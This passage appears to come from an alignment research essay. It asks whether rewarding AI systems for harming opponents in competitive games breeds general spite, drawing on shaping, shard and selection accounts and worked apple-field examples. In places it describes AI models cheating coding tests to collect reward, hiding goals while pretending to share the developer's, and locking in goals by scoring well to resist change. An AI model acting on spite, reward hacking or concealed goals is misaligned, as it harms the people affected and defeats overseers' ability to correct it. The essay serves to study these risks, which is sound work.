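# Does rewarding AI systems for harming opponents teach them to seek harm in general?

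## Competitive training and what counts as harming an opponent

Competitive training teaches an AI system by having it play against opponents and rewarding it for doing better than they do. Programs learned backgammon, Go and the video game Dota 2 this way, and researchers now apply the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The reward often comes just after the system does something bad to its opponent, such as capturing its pieces or blocking its path. The system may learn only to play the game, or it may also learn a tendency to harm others even where harm isn't rewarded.

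The difference matters when capable agents come into conflict. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines a conflict as costly when every party would have preferred some other available outcome. Self-interested agents have a reason to settle before a costly conflict starts. An agent that wants others to lose has a weaker reason, because the damage to the other side partly offsets its own losses.

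For example, suppose two agents dispute ten apples. If they fight, four apples rot and each agent has an even chance of winning the other six, so a fight is worth three apples to each on average. A self-interested agent accepts any split that gives it at least three, so both agents accept any division from 3–7 to 7–3. Now suppose each agent counts every apple the other gets as half an apple lost. A share of x apples is then worth x − ½(10 − x), a fight is worth 3 − 1½ = 1½, and each agent demands at least 4⅓ apples. The range of splits both accept has shrunk from four apples wide to one and a third. If each counts the other's apple as a whole apple lost, both accept only the exact 5–5 split. Agents who are unsure of each other's limits are more likely to miss a narrow range than a wide one, which is why Clifton expects such preferences to make every other cause of conflict worse.

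This motive is usually called spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. This excludes an agent that punishes only to deter, because its motivation isn't intrinsic. Since the motivation can be conditional, the definition includes vengefulness and hatred of one particular group, as well as a wish for anyone at all to do badly. General harm-seeking, a tendency to choose actions because they hurt others in settings where this brings no reward, is closest to the last of these, which is the broadest.

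Macé and colleagues list competitive training as a possible source of spite. When the best strategy involves hurting other agents, wanting to hurt them is a good proxy for wanting to score. They also observe that unconditional spite is rare in humans, despite plenty of competition in the species' past. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind their work, says in its *Model Persona Research Agenda* that it would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than actively malicious, because a powerful, malicious system could produce outcomes worse than the loss of everything valuable. Whether competition pushes systems toward malice was an open question in 2025, when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* asked whether agents whose reward depends on beating others become more prone to conflict than agents whose reward depends only on their own results.

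### The vocabulary of training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learning system, or agent, receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights. An episode is one play of the game from start to end. The return is the total reward an agent collects over an episode. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

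*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. It calls a game zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, and general-sum otherwise. Chess is zero-sum because one player's win is the other's loss. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are in a general-sum game because they can both get home safely or both crash.

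Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined these elements on a large scale in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write new two-player zero-sum games, checked the games automatically, and trained other language models on the resulting 336 variants. A player's return is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The same model plays both sides, and the training procedure takes each side in turn as the learner while treating the opponent as part of the environment. It has to train one side at a time because the average return over both players of a zero-sum game is always zero, so the model could not learn by trying to increase it.

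Li and colleagues used invented board games to improve models' reasoning. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it learned from a larger model's self-play, and to 64.9 after its own self-play. *SPIRAL* (2025) had already reported that training on zero-sum games improves reasoning on other tasks. Skills learned in a game do, then, transfer beyond it. This isn't evidence that a preference for harm also transfers, but it makes the possibility worth checking.

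### Two agents, some apples and a beam

In the example used throughout, two agents, A and B, walk around a small walled field. An agent gets one point for stepping on an apple, which grows back after a while. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit by the beam freezes for 25 time steps and cannot collect apples during that time.

The example is based on Gathering, a game that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built at DeepMind for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In Gathering, two hits from a beam removed a player from the map for a set time, rather than freezing them. Tagging an opponent this way earned no points, so a player could benefit from it only by reducing competition for apples. The game was general-sum, and the two players were separate learners rather than one system trained through self-play.

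The DeepMind team trained pairs of small networks for 40 million steps while varying how fast the apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out. Agents fired a lot where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and much less where apples were plentiful. Where apples were very plentiful, even the agents that gave the most weight to future rewards did not learn to attack, because apples reappeared faster than one agent could pick them and removing a rival brought no benefit. Elsewhere, agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, probably because the benefit of tagging comes only later. Agents with larger networks also fired more, which the team attributed to extra capacity helping the attacker most, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

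*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's own summary for the public, fairly describes the larger networks as behaving less cooperatively. We cannot infer from the number of shots alone that the agents were aggressive, because the count doesn't show what produced the shots. The count itself also needs careful interpretation. During training the agents took a random action at least one time in ten, and the beam was one of eight actions, so an agent whose policy never selected the beam would still have fired it about a dozen times in a 1,000-step episode.

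The game has lasted. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version with a 25-step removal to study policies that language models write.

### When reward follows harm

An apple-picking program does not suffer in any obvious sense, so we define harm in a game by its effect on return. Agent A harms agent B when A's action leaves B with a lower return than B would have had if A had stood still. Reward is harm-contingent when it reliably follows such actions. Harm and reward can be linked in quite different ways.

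Sometimes the designer rewards the harm directly. A might get a point for every freeze, or A's score might be its own apples minus B's. If both agents are scored by subtraction, the game is zero-sum, and any move that improves A's prospects worsens B's by the same amount. In Gathering, harm only leads to reward. A gets nothing for the hit itself but scores points for the apples it then picks undisturbed. The same holds in a related apple game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), where a tagged player sits out 50 steps and loses only what it could have picked in that time. In other cases, harm merely accompanies reward. If A takes an apple that B was walking towards, B is worse off, but A would have taken the apple for the same point if B weren't there.

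The scoring rule greatly changes an agent's incentives. Suppose A could pick one apple in the time it takes to line up a shot, and each agent would normally gather five apples in the next 25 steps. With B frozen, A gathers eight.

- If only A's own apples count, the shot is worth 3 − 1 = 2 points.
- If B's apples count against A, the shot is worth 2 + 5 = 7.
- In a rich field, where A can pick only five whether or not B is around, the shot is worth −1 if only A's apples count.
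- In the same rich field, with B's apples counting against A, it is worth −1 + 5 = 4.

When resources are abundant, agents rewarded only for their own score stay peaceful, as they did in Gathering, but agents rewarded for their score minus their opponents' do not. Clifton describes the same pressure to harm opponents in any procedure that keeps the agents that score best relative to their opponents. Under such a procedure, an agent has reason to give up some of its own score if doing so lowers its opponents' scores by more.

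Knowing how an agent was rewarded does not settle what it learned, since any of these schemes could in principle produce an agent with or without spite.

### What the agent might have learned

Suppose agent A trained in a field with few apples and now freezes its opponent, B, at nearly every opportunity. A may have learned to hurt others, with B's loss as the aim. It may have learned to gain or to win, and freezes B to get more apples or a higher score than B. Or it may have learned a tactic with no aim behind it. In Gathering, each agent saw its opponent as a red shape, so a rule like "fire when a red shape is straight ahead and apples are nearby" would have worked very well.

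In the training field, all of these produce the same shots, so watching more games won't separate them. A field where freezing B loses A apples and gains it nothing might. A wall would separate two orchards, so that B's absence frees no fruit for A, but the beam could still pass over it. The test would deduct two apples for every shot and keep no ranking. Learning would be switched off so that the test doesn't retrain the agent.

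| What A learned | Training field | Freezing costs apples and gains nothing; familiar scene | Same costs; unfamiliar scene and a new way to hurt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hurt others | Freezes B | Freezes B | Hurts B |
| To gain or win | Freezes B | Leaves B alone | Leaves B alone |
| To fire on certain cues | Freezes B | Freezes B | Leaves B alone |

A hasty experimenter would misread the middle column. If an agent gives up apples to freeze B, getting apples isn't its goal, but it could be acting out of habit rather than a desire to harm B. Only testing it in a different setting can distinguish the two.

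An agent that is only trying to collect apples might also keep firing by mistake, because a small network with its learning switched off may be unable to detect that the rules have changed. The test should also have no ranking, since an agent that has learned to finish ahead will give up two apples to make B lose five, and would look spiteful in any test that still had a winner. A mildly spiteful agent might be unwilling to give up two apples, so the number given up should vary.

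Economists run a similar test on people, called the money-burning game. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants received 40 tokens, worth £0.40, which they could spend on cutting the bonuses of people who had done an earlier task. The experimenters told them that burning would earn nobody any money. But participants also had a grievance, because some of the targets had got their money by looking up a language model's answer. A person who pays in that situation is spiteful in the sense of Macé and colleagues, at least under those conditions. The same person might not burn the earnings of a blameless stranger, so a test for general harm-seeking in AI agents also has to include victims who have done nothing to provoke it.

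### Shaping, in different senses

Which of these lessons a network learns depends on how reward changes it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that lead to rewarded actions, and that it is a mistake to treat reward as a goal the designer gives the agent. A computation here is a part of the network's processing that makes certain actions more likely in response to certain inputs. On this shaping account, a robot rewarded for putting trash away develops stronger routines for spotting and grabbing trash, but not necessarily any interest in reward. For A, the account predicts stronger computations for spotting B and aiming at it, and perhaps broader ones for making B worse off, since A gains when B loses. The context reply is that whatever grows stronger in the game stays tied to the game's cues and rules.

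Two established terms sound confusingly similar. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards along the way to speed up learning. If A was slow to discover the beam, for example, the designer might add a tenth of a point for every hit. A would then be rewarded directly for harm that had previously only led to reward.

In opponent shaping, an agent acts to influence what another agent learns. If A freezes B every time B enters the northern half of the field, B will learn to stay south, leaving the northern apples to A. Early on, A may lose more apples than it gains. An experimenter who looked only at those early episodes could easily mistake A's behaviour for spite, because A would be giving up apples to hurt B with no visible return.

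## The argument that rewarding harm builds a general tendency to harm

Suppose agent A has trained for a long time in a field with few apples, where it collects more whenever it freezes agent B. The argument that A will come to seek harm in general has five steps:

1. A's network already contains some representation of B's loss, meaning a pattern of activity that appears when B is doing badly or is about to.
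2. This representation contributes to A's actions, so A is more likely to fire when a shot would set B back.
3. Reward follows, because a frozen B leaves more apples for A.
4. Credit assignment, the process that divides an update among the parts of the network, strengthens the path from the representation to the action.
5. The strengthened path becomes active in new settings. When A could cause someone else a loss, the path pushes A to cause it.

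No single text makes the whole argument. Turner claims that credit assignment strengthens what led to reward, and gives some reasons to expect the result to reach beyond the training task. But the examples in *Reward is not the optimization target* are about eating pizza and clearing up trash, and Turner doesn't discuss opponents. Macé and colleagues claim that hurting others leads to reward in competitive environments. They leave open whether networks learn to act on representations of other agents' gains and losses, and say that evidence that networks don't, even after long training with other agents, might be a reason to abandon work on spite. So the idea that credit assignment acts on a representation of B's loss, and the prediction that this representation would carry harm into new settings, are both applications of Turner's account to competitive games.

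An earlier essay, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), comes close to this conclusion but doesn't give a mechanism. It suggests that competition between humans drove much of our deception, manipulation and desire for power, and that later training on useful tasks may not override dangerous motivations an AI developed while competing with other agents. A reader commented that honesty also arose among competing humans.

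Reward can follow harm, as it did in Gathering. But it is uncertain whether A's network represents B's loss at all, and whether the reward strengthens a tendency to cause loss in general or a tendency to freeze a red shape near apples.

### What reward strengthens

Turner illustrates the shaping account with someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person doesn't automatically come to want reward for its own sake. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought too.

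By the same reasoning, what A learns depends on what its network was computing when A fired. If the network was tracking apples, reward strengthens apple-tracking, however badly B fared. Turner also asks why anyone would expect an early agent to think about reward rather than the blue walls of the room it works in. This question is also a problem for the harm argument. Unlike the walls, B's loss helps cause A's reward. But a red shape in line with the beam predicts a successful shot just as well, and a network can detect the shape much more easily than the loss.

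In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay. The original version described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, which Turner decided was not true in general. The corrected version describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A policy gradient changes each connection in whatever direction makes the rewarded action more likely, so a connection can grow even if it had no influence on the action, provided its input was active at the time. Suppose A's network represents B's setbacks only because this helps it predict where B will go next. The representation doesn't influence the decision to fire, but rewarding the shot can connect the two. The argument's second step therefore assumes more than it has to, because the representation must be active but doesn't have to contribute to the decision yet. But rewarding the shot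 also strengthens connections from everything else that was active, including the red shape and the nearby apples.

In September 2023, Turner further limited the essay's scope to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly and don't plan with an explicit model of the world. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. This limit excludes the agents in Gathering, which learned to estimate how much reward each action would bring and then mostly took the action with the highest estimate. Turner expects the main lessons to hold for other methods, but also expects the choice of method to affect which values an agent develops.

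#### Existing concepts

The essay's best support for the idea that harm spreads to new settings is in a footnote, where Turner suggests that training more easily changes a network in ways that fit concepts it already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can readily learn to run from large furry animals. Turner relates this to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small update on one input changes a network's output on another. If rewarding a shot at B noticeably changes how the network negotiates wages, the kernel links those two situations strongly.

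A small network that starts from random weights has no concept of another agent's loss for training to reinforce. It would have to develop one during training, which Macé and colleagues think is more likely when an agent can easily observe what others want. A language model has already learned about cruelty, revenge and humiliation from human text, so the argument is stronger for language models than for the networks in Gathering. But the model has also learned what games are, and that taking someone's bishop is no insult, and training could reinforce that concept just as easily. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training elicits and refines a character the model already learned to simulate from text. On their account, whether the model learns to seek harm in general depends on what sort of character it takes a ruthless player to be.

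#### Many games instead of one

Turner also considers agents trained on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Each task strengthens its own narrow routines, but all of them could strengthen any thinking about reward. Training on games could strengthen a computation for harming opponents in the same way. Suppose a model plays the 336 games of GameSmith, and each game supplies 100 rewarded moves with equal effects. A computation for making the opponent worse off would get 33,600 updates if one network could use it in every game, compared with 100 for a computation that is useful in only one game.

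A computation for winning would also get 33,600. In a two-player zero-sum game, winning and making the opponent lose are the same event, so adding more such games doesn't separate the two computations. Adding tasks without an opponent does. If the model also solves puzzles alone, a computation for doing well is reinforced there too, while one for hurting opponents isn't. So training on many competitive games favours harm-seeking over narrow tactics, but adding non-competitive tasks favours broader motives over harm-seeking. Turner cautions that a broad curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and this applies here too.

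*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that scores well without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training favours reasoning about reward, even when it is rare at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when the starting probability and the diversity are both on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying diversity by roughly the same factor. The same logic should apply to any computation that helps in every environment, but according to a comment on *Physics of RL*, what the agent learns in one environment has to transfer to the others. If a computation for harming opponents in chess shares nothing with one for harming them in poker, the 33,600 updates don't combine to strengthen a general one.

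### Values that depend on context

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into a research programme called shard theory. *Shard Theory*, an introduction on the Alignment Forum, defines a shard as a computation that steers behaviour and becomes active in certain contexts. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens its circuits, making it more likely to activate again on "similar cognitive inputs". An agent can have many shards, and its behaviour depends on which are active and how strongly each one influences it. A might have one shard for approaching apples and another for freezing B, with the second inactive whenever B is out of sight.

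Shard theory can support either side. Someone who expects harm to stay in the game can argue that a shard needs its context, and that offices and hospitals contain no red shapes, beams or apples. Someone who expects it to spread can reply that the context is "cognitive", meaning that the input to the circuit has to be similar, and that input may be several layers inside the network. If the circuit responds to a signal that means "this agent is about to lose something", a business rival short of cash could activate it, even though nothing on the screen looks like Gathering. Shard theorists also expect shards to concern things in an agent's picture of the world more than raw sensations, which makes B's loss a likelier object than a patch of red. But "B stuck while apples are nearby" is also part of that picture, and it is specific to the game. Whether the harm spreads therefore depends on what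 the circuit responds to, which shard theory doesn't settle.

A shard can also be dangerous without being general. Suppose A hurts others only when they are weaker and have something it could use. Those conditions are common, so the shard could do a lot of harm even though it falls short of general harm-seeking. If A values the hurt for its own sake, the shard would count as spite.

Turner has since become less committed to forecasting which shards will form. In a later note on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner expects the most important AI systems to be language models with tools, and doubts that the networks inside them will be agents with their own drives. If that is right, A is a poor guide to those systems, and the argument has to be made again for a model whose goals come partly from its instructions.

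### Spite as a proxy for reward

Macé and colleagues raise a similar concern without relying on circuits. They ask which motives would perform well in training and describe four ways spite could be one of them.

Spite can work as a commitment. If others believe that a system, A, will accept heavy losses to hurt anyone who crosses it, they will give in more often, and A's score will rise. This depends on the others having some idea of what A is like. Spite is most likely to help in this way in games like Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each does better by holding course if the other swerves.

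An AI could also learn to value retaliation by imitating people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Or spite could come from a harmless lesson that generalises badly. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that keep the peace because each would punish any offence forever. Since no agent ever has an offence to punish, training never corrects how severe the threat is.

The remaining route, spite as a direct proxy for reward, is closest to the case of A and B. Suppose a developer keeps whichever agent collects more apples. A expects to finish with 5, and B is equally likely to finish with 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, so A finishes ahead in two cases out of six. Now suppose A uses the time it needs to collect one apple to fire a shot that makes B lose three. A finishes with 4 and B with anything from 0 to 5, so A finishes ahead in four cases out of six. The shot doubles A's chance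 of being kept, even though A collects less. An agent that liked seeing B lose apples would take this shot without doing the calculation.

This pressure is greatest with two agents. In a field of a hundred where only the top scorer survives, an agent that shoots one rival gives up an apple and mostly helps the other ninety-eight. GameSmith uses two-player zero-sum games throughout, and these are close to the most favourable conditions for learning spite as a proxy.

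#### What developers could change

Several proposed remedies follow from these routes. Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, or add some reward for benefiting others. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken. They could search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there. Where a system learns from people, developers could filter the data and tell demonstrators not to retaliate pointlessly. Macé and colleagues make an exception for zero-sum games that serve safety, such as Debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

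Under own-apples scoring with scarce apples, a shot in the apple field gained A 2 points and lost B 5. If A values each of B's apples at a fraction w of one of its own, the shot is worth 2 − 5w to A, which is negative once w is above 0.4. To make shooting unattractive, a developer would therefore have to give A more than a token concern for B, but would not have to make A value B's apples as much as its own.

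Scoring A on its own apples would not be enough, because the shot would still be worth 2. Someone who accepts the shaping account should therefore want to change the field as well as the scoring.

Macé and colleagues don't want agents that never punish, since the threat of punishment can deter bad behaviour. So developers would need tests that distinguish spite from sensible deterrence without making the AI much less capable. An AI with good values might also get worse deals if others know it isn't spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because others often won't be able to tell how spiteful an AI is.

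#### Does the order of training matter?

Whether any of these changes would last depends on how an AI's goals form. One possibility Macé and colleagues consider is that training is highly path-dependent, meaning that early experience has lasting effects. An agent first picks up a loose set of proxy motives, such as "harm others in such-and-such circumstances", which at some point settle into a fairly coherent goal. The agent then understands its training well enough to score highly in order to protect that goal, and further training may no longer change it. A developer who wants to prevent spite would have to predict both which proxies a training environment produces and what goal they turn into. Critics of shard theory doubt that anyone can predict the goal. In 2023, Macé and colleagues thought the debate was too undeveloped to settle.

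If training has low path dependence, the order of events in training hardly matters. The result depends on which policies score best and which of those are easiest for networks to learn. Developers could then reduce spite mostly by choosing a scoring rule that doesn't reward beating others. This could still fail if networks tend to learn hidden goals and only pretend to share the developer's, because we could then infer little about what the AI wants from the scoring rule.

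### Selection and shaping

According to the proxy argument, which is a selection argument, training will favour motives that score well, however they arise. The shaping account instead explains the effect of each update by what was active in the network when the reward arrived. People often treat the two as interchangeable, and in many cases they lead to the same prediction.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025, puts selection arguments into a general form. It describes an AI's decisions as the product of many computations, which it calls cognitive patterns. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. How common a pattern is at the end of training also depends on how likely it was at the start, which is affected by factors such as what the model learned from text and how simple the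 pattern is. This resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence adjusts a prior belief.

The model implies that training favours agents that seek whatever goes along with being selected. In a zero-sum game, B's loss goes along with A's win, so an agent that seeks B's loss scores as well as one that seeks to win. In Gathering, only A's own apples count. An agent that likes hurting B will waste time shooting in rich parts of the field, where a shot is worth −1, so it will do worse than an agent that only wants apples. The selection argument therefore implies that training on zero-sum games should produce more harm-seeking than training in Gathering, provided that Gathering's fields vary enough for the wasted shots to affect scores.

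We cannot tell from scores whether a zero-sum game produces a wish to win or a wish for others to lose, so the answer has to come from the system's starting tendencies. The behavioral selection model describes several, none of which obviously favours malice, but doesn't rank them by strength. A bias towards simplicity might favour a single general motive, while a bias towards speed might favour quick reactions to familiar cues, which need less computation. A language model might also begin with a strong tendency towards whatever its developers described as good behaviour.

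The behavioral selection model also allows for an agent with a patchwork of motives, each active in its own context. Such an agent can score perfectly in training. But it may meet a new training environment for which it has no motive, even though it knows which actions would be rewarded there. Training then strengthens whichever broader motive leads to those actions. Similarly, language models learn general patterns in text because a general pattern helps on many more passages than a memorised one. However, if developers use only a handful of scoring rules, one motive for each rule may be enough. A model could learn to crush its opponents whenever it recognises a competitive game, without needing that motive elsewhere.

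A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, which may matter more than selection.

#### Where the predictions differ

The selection and shaping accounts disagree most clearly about whether the order of events matters. Suppose one copy of A starts in a rich field, where each shot means one less apple, and learns never to fire. Another starts in a scarce field and learns to fire constantly. Both then train for a long time in the scarce field. On a pure selection account, they should end up alike, since firing is rewarded there. On the shaping account, the peaceful copy may never fire often enough to learn this, because reward can't strengthen an action that never happens. The write-up of the behavioral selection model gives a similar example, in which an AI gets caught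 exploiting its scoring a few times early on and never tries a subtler version that would have been rewarded. It acknowledges that if motives mostly form this way, the model won't be much help in predicting them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores at the start.

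The reverse order is more worrying. Suppose the aggressive copy moves to a field with plentiful apples, where shooting no longer increases its reward. It will probably stop firing, but training could produce this change either by weakening the computation for harming B or by adding one that suppresses firing when apples are plentiful. The copy would behave the same way in that field in both cases, but in the second the harmful computation would still be there. A selection argument gives no reason to expect a computation to survive once it stops increasing reward, but it also doesn't show that training will remove a computation that is only inactive.

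The other disagreement is about harm that accompanies reward without causing it. Suppose A can't attack, but every apple it picks happens to be one B was walking towards. Wanting B to lose would earn A no extra reward, because an agent that ignored B would pick the same apples. Under the behavioral selection model, a correlation matters only if acting on it improves an agent's chance of being selected, so harm-seeking has no advantage here. Under the shaping account, if a representation of B's loss is active each time A scores, an update can still connect it to A's actions, even though the loss didn't cause the reward. This connection should weaken once A also meets plenty of apples that B doesn't want, because B's loss then no longer predicts which actions are rewarded.

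Researchers could test this by training one group of agents to collect apples that their opponents always want and another to collect apples that their opponents never want, with no means of attack for either group. They would then give both groups a beam and a chance to hurt someone at a small loss to themselves. If the first group hurt others more often, selection for useful harm could not explain the difference.

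### When reward itself is the goal

All of this assumes that agents learn to value something other than reward. Turner's critics object that for many systems, reward is the target. Some algorithms are designed to pursue it, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which searches possible moves for those with the best predicted result. Turner accepts that reward can be the target in some such cases. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly updates a table of how much future reward each situation offers, and under the right conditions it provably ends with the policy that gets the most. But Turner points out that those conditions don't hold for real agents, which can't try everything. A robot, for example, would soon destroy itself if it tried every available action.

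The objection also applies to policy gradients, because a simple training method can produce a network that does its own learning. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A basic network learns to pull left. If its training stops and the rewards then switch sides, it keeps pulling left. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. If it can see its past rewards and is trained on many such switches, it can adapt to a new switch after training stops. It will pull the wrong lever a few times, get no reward, and change sides. Its weights haven't changed, but it behaves as though it were seeking reward.

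Turner's original reasoning has a separate problem when applied to language models. In 2022 Turner argued that an agent would develop other motives before it knew enough to think about reward, so training would have no early thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. Turner has conceded this mistake and now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously as a system's main motive.

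Critics point to language models that cheat on coding tasks by exploiting the tests. Turner replied in December 2025 that a model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass, but that this doesn't show it cares about the reward recorded during training. Olli Järviniemi, a researcher who reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls this kind of cheating a real example of reward-seeking, and considers this compatible with Turner's basic point that reward is not by definition an agent's goal. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call a motive that nobody can observe directly.

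If Turner's critics are right, the argument for general harm-seeking gets weaker, because an agent that only wants reward has no interest in B's suffering. It should stop firing once it notices that shots no longer earn reward, just as the recurrent network switches levers, whereas an agent that had come to value B's loss would keep firing. The reward-seeking agent would still be dangerous, because it would hurt anyone if it believed that doing so would earn reward.

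With language models, researchers can test this by changing what a model believes about its reward. A model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint project with OpenAI, therefore trains models on artificial documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. The method wasn't designed to study spite, but it would suit a model that has learned to attack opponents in games. One copy would be trained to believe that graders reward needless damage to an opponent, and another that graders penalise it. If only the first copy kept attacking, the model would be pursuing reward. If both kept attacking, researchers would still have to test them in an unfamiliar setting to find out whether the cause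 was malice or habit.

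## The reply that learning stays tied to the game, with a worked calculation

Someone who makes the context reply can accept that reward strengthens something each time agent A freezes agent B and picks the extra apples, but dispute what it strengthens. Game cues, such as a red shape in line with the beam, may predict reward at least as well as harm to B does. Where B's loss equals A's gain, a network doesn't need to represent B's loss separately. And if harming others reduces A's reward in other settings, training there should remove the behavior. These points have some force, but how much harm would still spread depends on the mix of games, as a small calculation helps show.

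### Cues that compete with harm

Suppose A is rewarded only for its own apples and trains in both scarce and rich fields. A rule to fire whenever a shot will hurt B wastes shots in the rich fields. A rule to fire at a red shape when apples are few works every time, so training favours the second rule. If A trains only in scarce fields, the two rules do equally well and training favours neither. Turner makes a similar point in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If an agent's goal happens to be the only red object around, selecting the agent for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

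When two cues predict equally well, networks tend to use the one that is easier to extract from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, using artificial data in which two features each predicted the correct label. They varied how reliable each feature was and how strongly it showed up in the input. When both were 90% reliable, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When one feature was amplified enough, the networks preferred it even if it was less reliable than the other. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme result, in which networks used only the simplest feature even though every feature predicted the label perfectly.

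In the apple field the red shape is the easier cue, so these results support the context reply, although they come from classification tasks, where a network learns from labelled examples and takes no actions. They support it less for language models. If a text game's rules include the sentence "your opponent loses two turns", the input states the harm directly, and a language model may detect it as easily as anything on the board.

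### When one side's loss is the other's gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is minus the other's. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) gives a standard formula, which it traces to the 1880s, for how much a player cares about others. The player maximises λ times its own payoff plus (1 − λ) times the other player's, where λ is between 0 and 1. In a zero-sum game, this equals (2λ − 1) times its own payoff, so any player with λ above ½ ranks all outcomes exactly as a selfish player does.

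Spite likewise can't be detected from A's choices. If A counts each point B gets as w points lost, A's total is its own payoff times (1 + w). With w = ½, a win is worth 1.5 instead of 1 and a loss −1.5 instead of −1, which changes none of A's choices, even between gambles. A player that cares only about B's loss would also make the same moves.

A network may therefore not need a separate representation of B's loss. An estimate of how well A is doing contains everything A needs to play well, and an estimate of how badly B is doing would be the same number. Training often produces the estimate for A directly. One standard algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, trains a network, alongside the policy, to predict the agent's own return but not anyone else's.

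For the same reason, inferring the players' rewards from their behaviour wouldn't help. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is generally impossible without extra assumptions, but possible, up to a constant, in certain symmetric zero-sum games. The zero-sum assumption helps there by treating one player's gain and the other's loss as a single quantity, so we can't use the method to determine which of the two a player seeks.

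The problem extends beyond board games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that scoring by subtraction makes any two-player game zero-sum. This scoring therefore hides the difference between the two motives even in a field with plenty for both players.

Paying A for B's success, one of the remedies that Macé and colleagues suggest, also doesn't help if the game stays strictly zero-sum. Adding a fraction c of B's payoff to A's multiplies A's payoff by (1 − c), so the same moves remain best for any c below 1. The developer has to change the game. For example, the loser could earn a little for each piece it has left at the end, at no cost to the winner. An agent that only wanted to win would then have no reason to take pieces it didn't need, while an agent that wanted its opponent to do badly would take them anyway. Adding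 a third player also separates the two motives, because A can then hurt B in a way that benefits only C.

### Harm that costs reward

Training should discourage harm in any setting it includes where harm lowers the agent's reward, just as training in rich fields discourages A from firing there. Developers who train a language model on games will usually train it on other tasks too, such as coding, where harming the user rarely earns reward.

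Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a reason to doubt that a competitive outlook always leaves players worse off. They consider players who treat every game as zero-sum and follow rules suited to such games, such as maximin, which picks the action with the best worst case, and minimax, which picks the action that most limits what the opponent can get. In some games where both sides could gain, two maximin players each earn more than two players at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Maximin players could even spread through a population of equilibrium players. Their advantage can survive small changes in the payoffs, and examples exist for every size of game in which both players have at least two actions and one has at least three.

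This result is about caution more than malice, and it compares fixed rules, whereas a policy gradient adjusts an agent's choices within each game. Training would therefore move the agent away from maximin wherever another action earned more reward against the current opponent. Hargreaves Heap and Seven undermine the general claim that zero-sum habits must reduce reward, but they don't show that training would preserve a preference for harm. Macé and colleagues give a more direct example of such a habit surviving in people. They note that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, which presumably loses them some good deals.

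Even where harm reduces reward, training might teach A to avoid harm only in that setting. We need to know what each update changes to see how much of the general tendency would remain.

### The policy-gradient formula

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the general form of the policy gradient. With x for the situation the agent is in, it is:

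g = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | xₜ) ]

- θ is the set of all the network's weights, and g is the direction in which training moves them.
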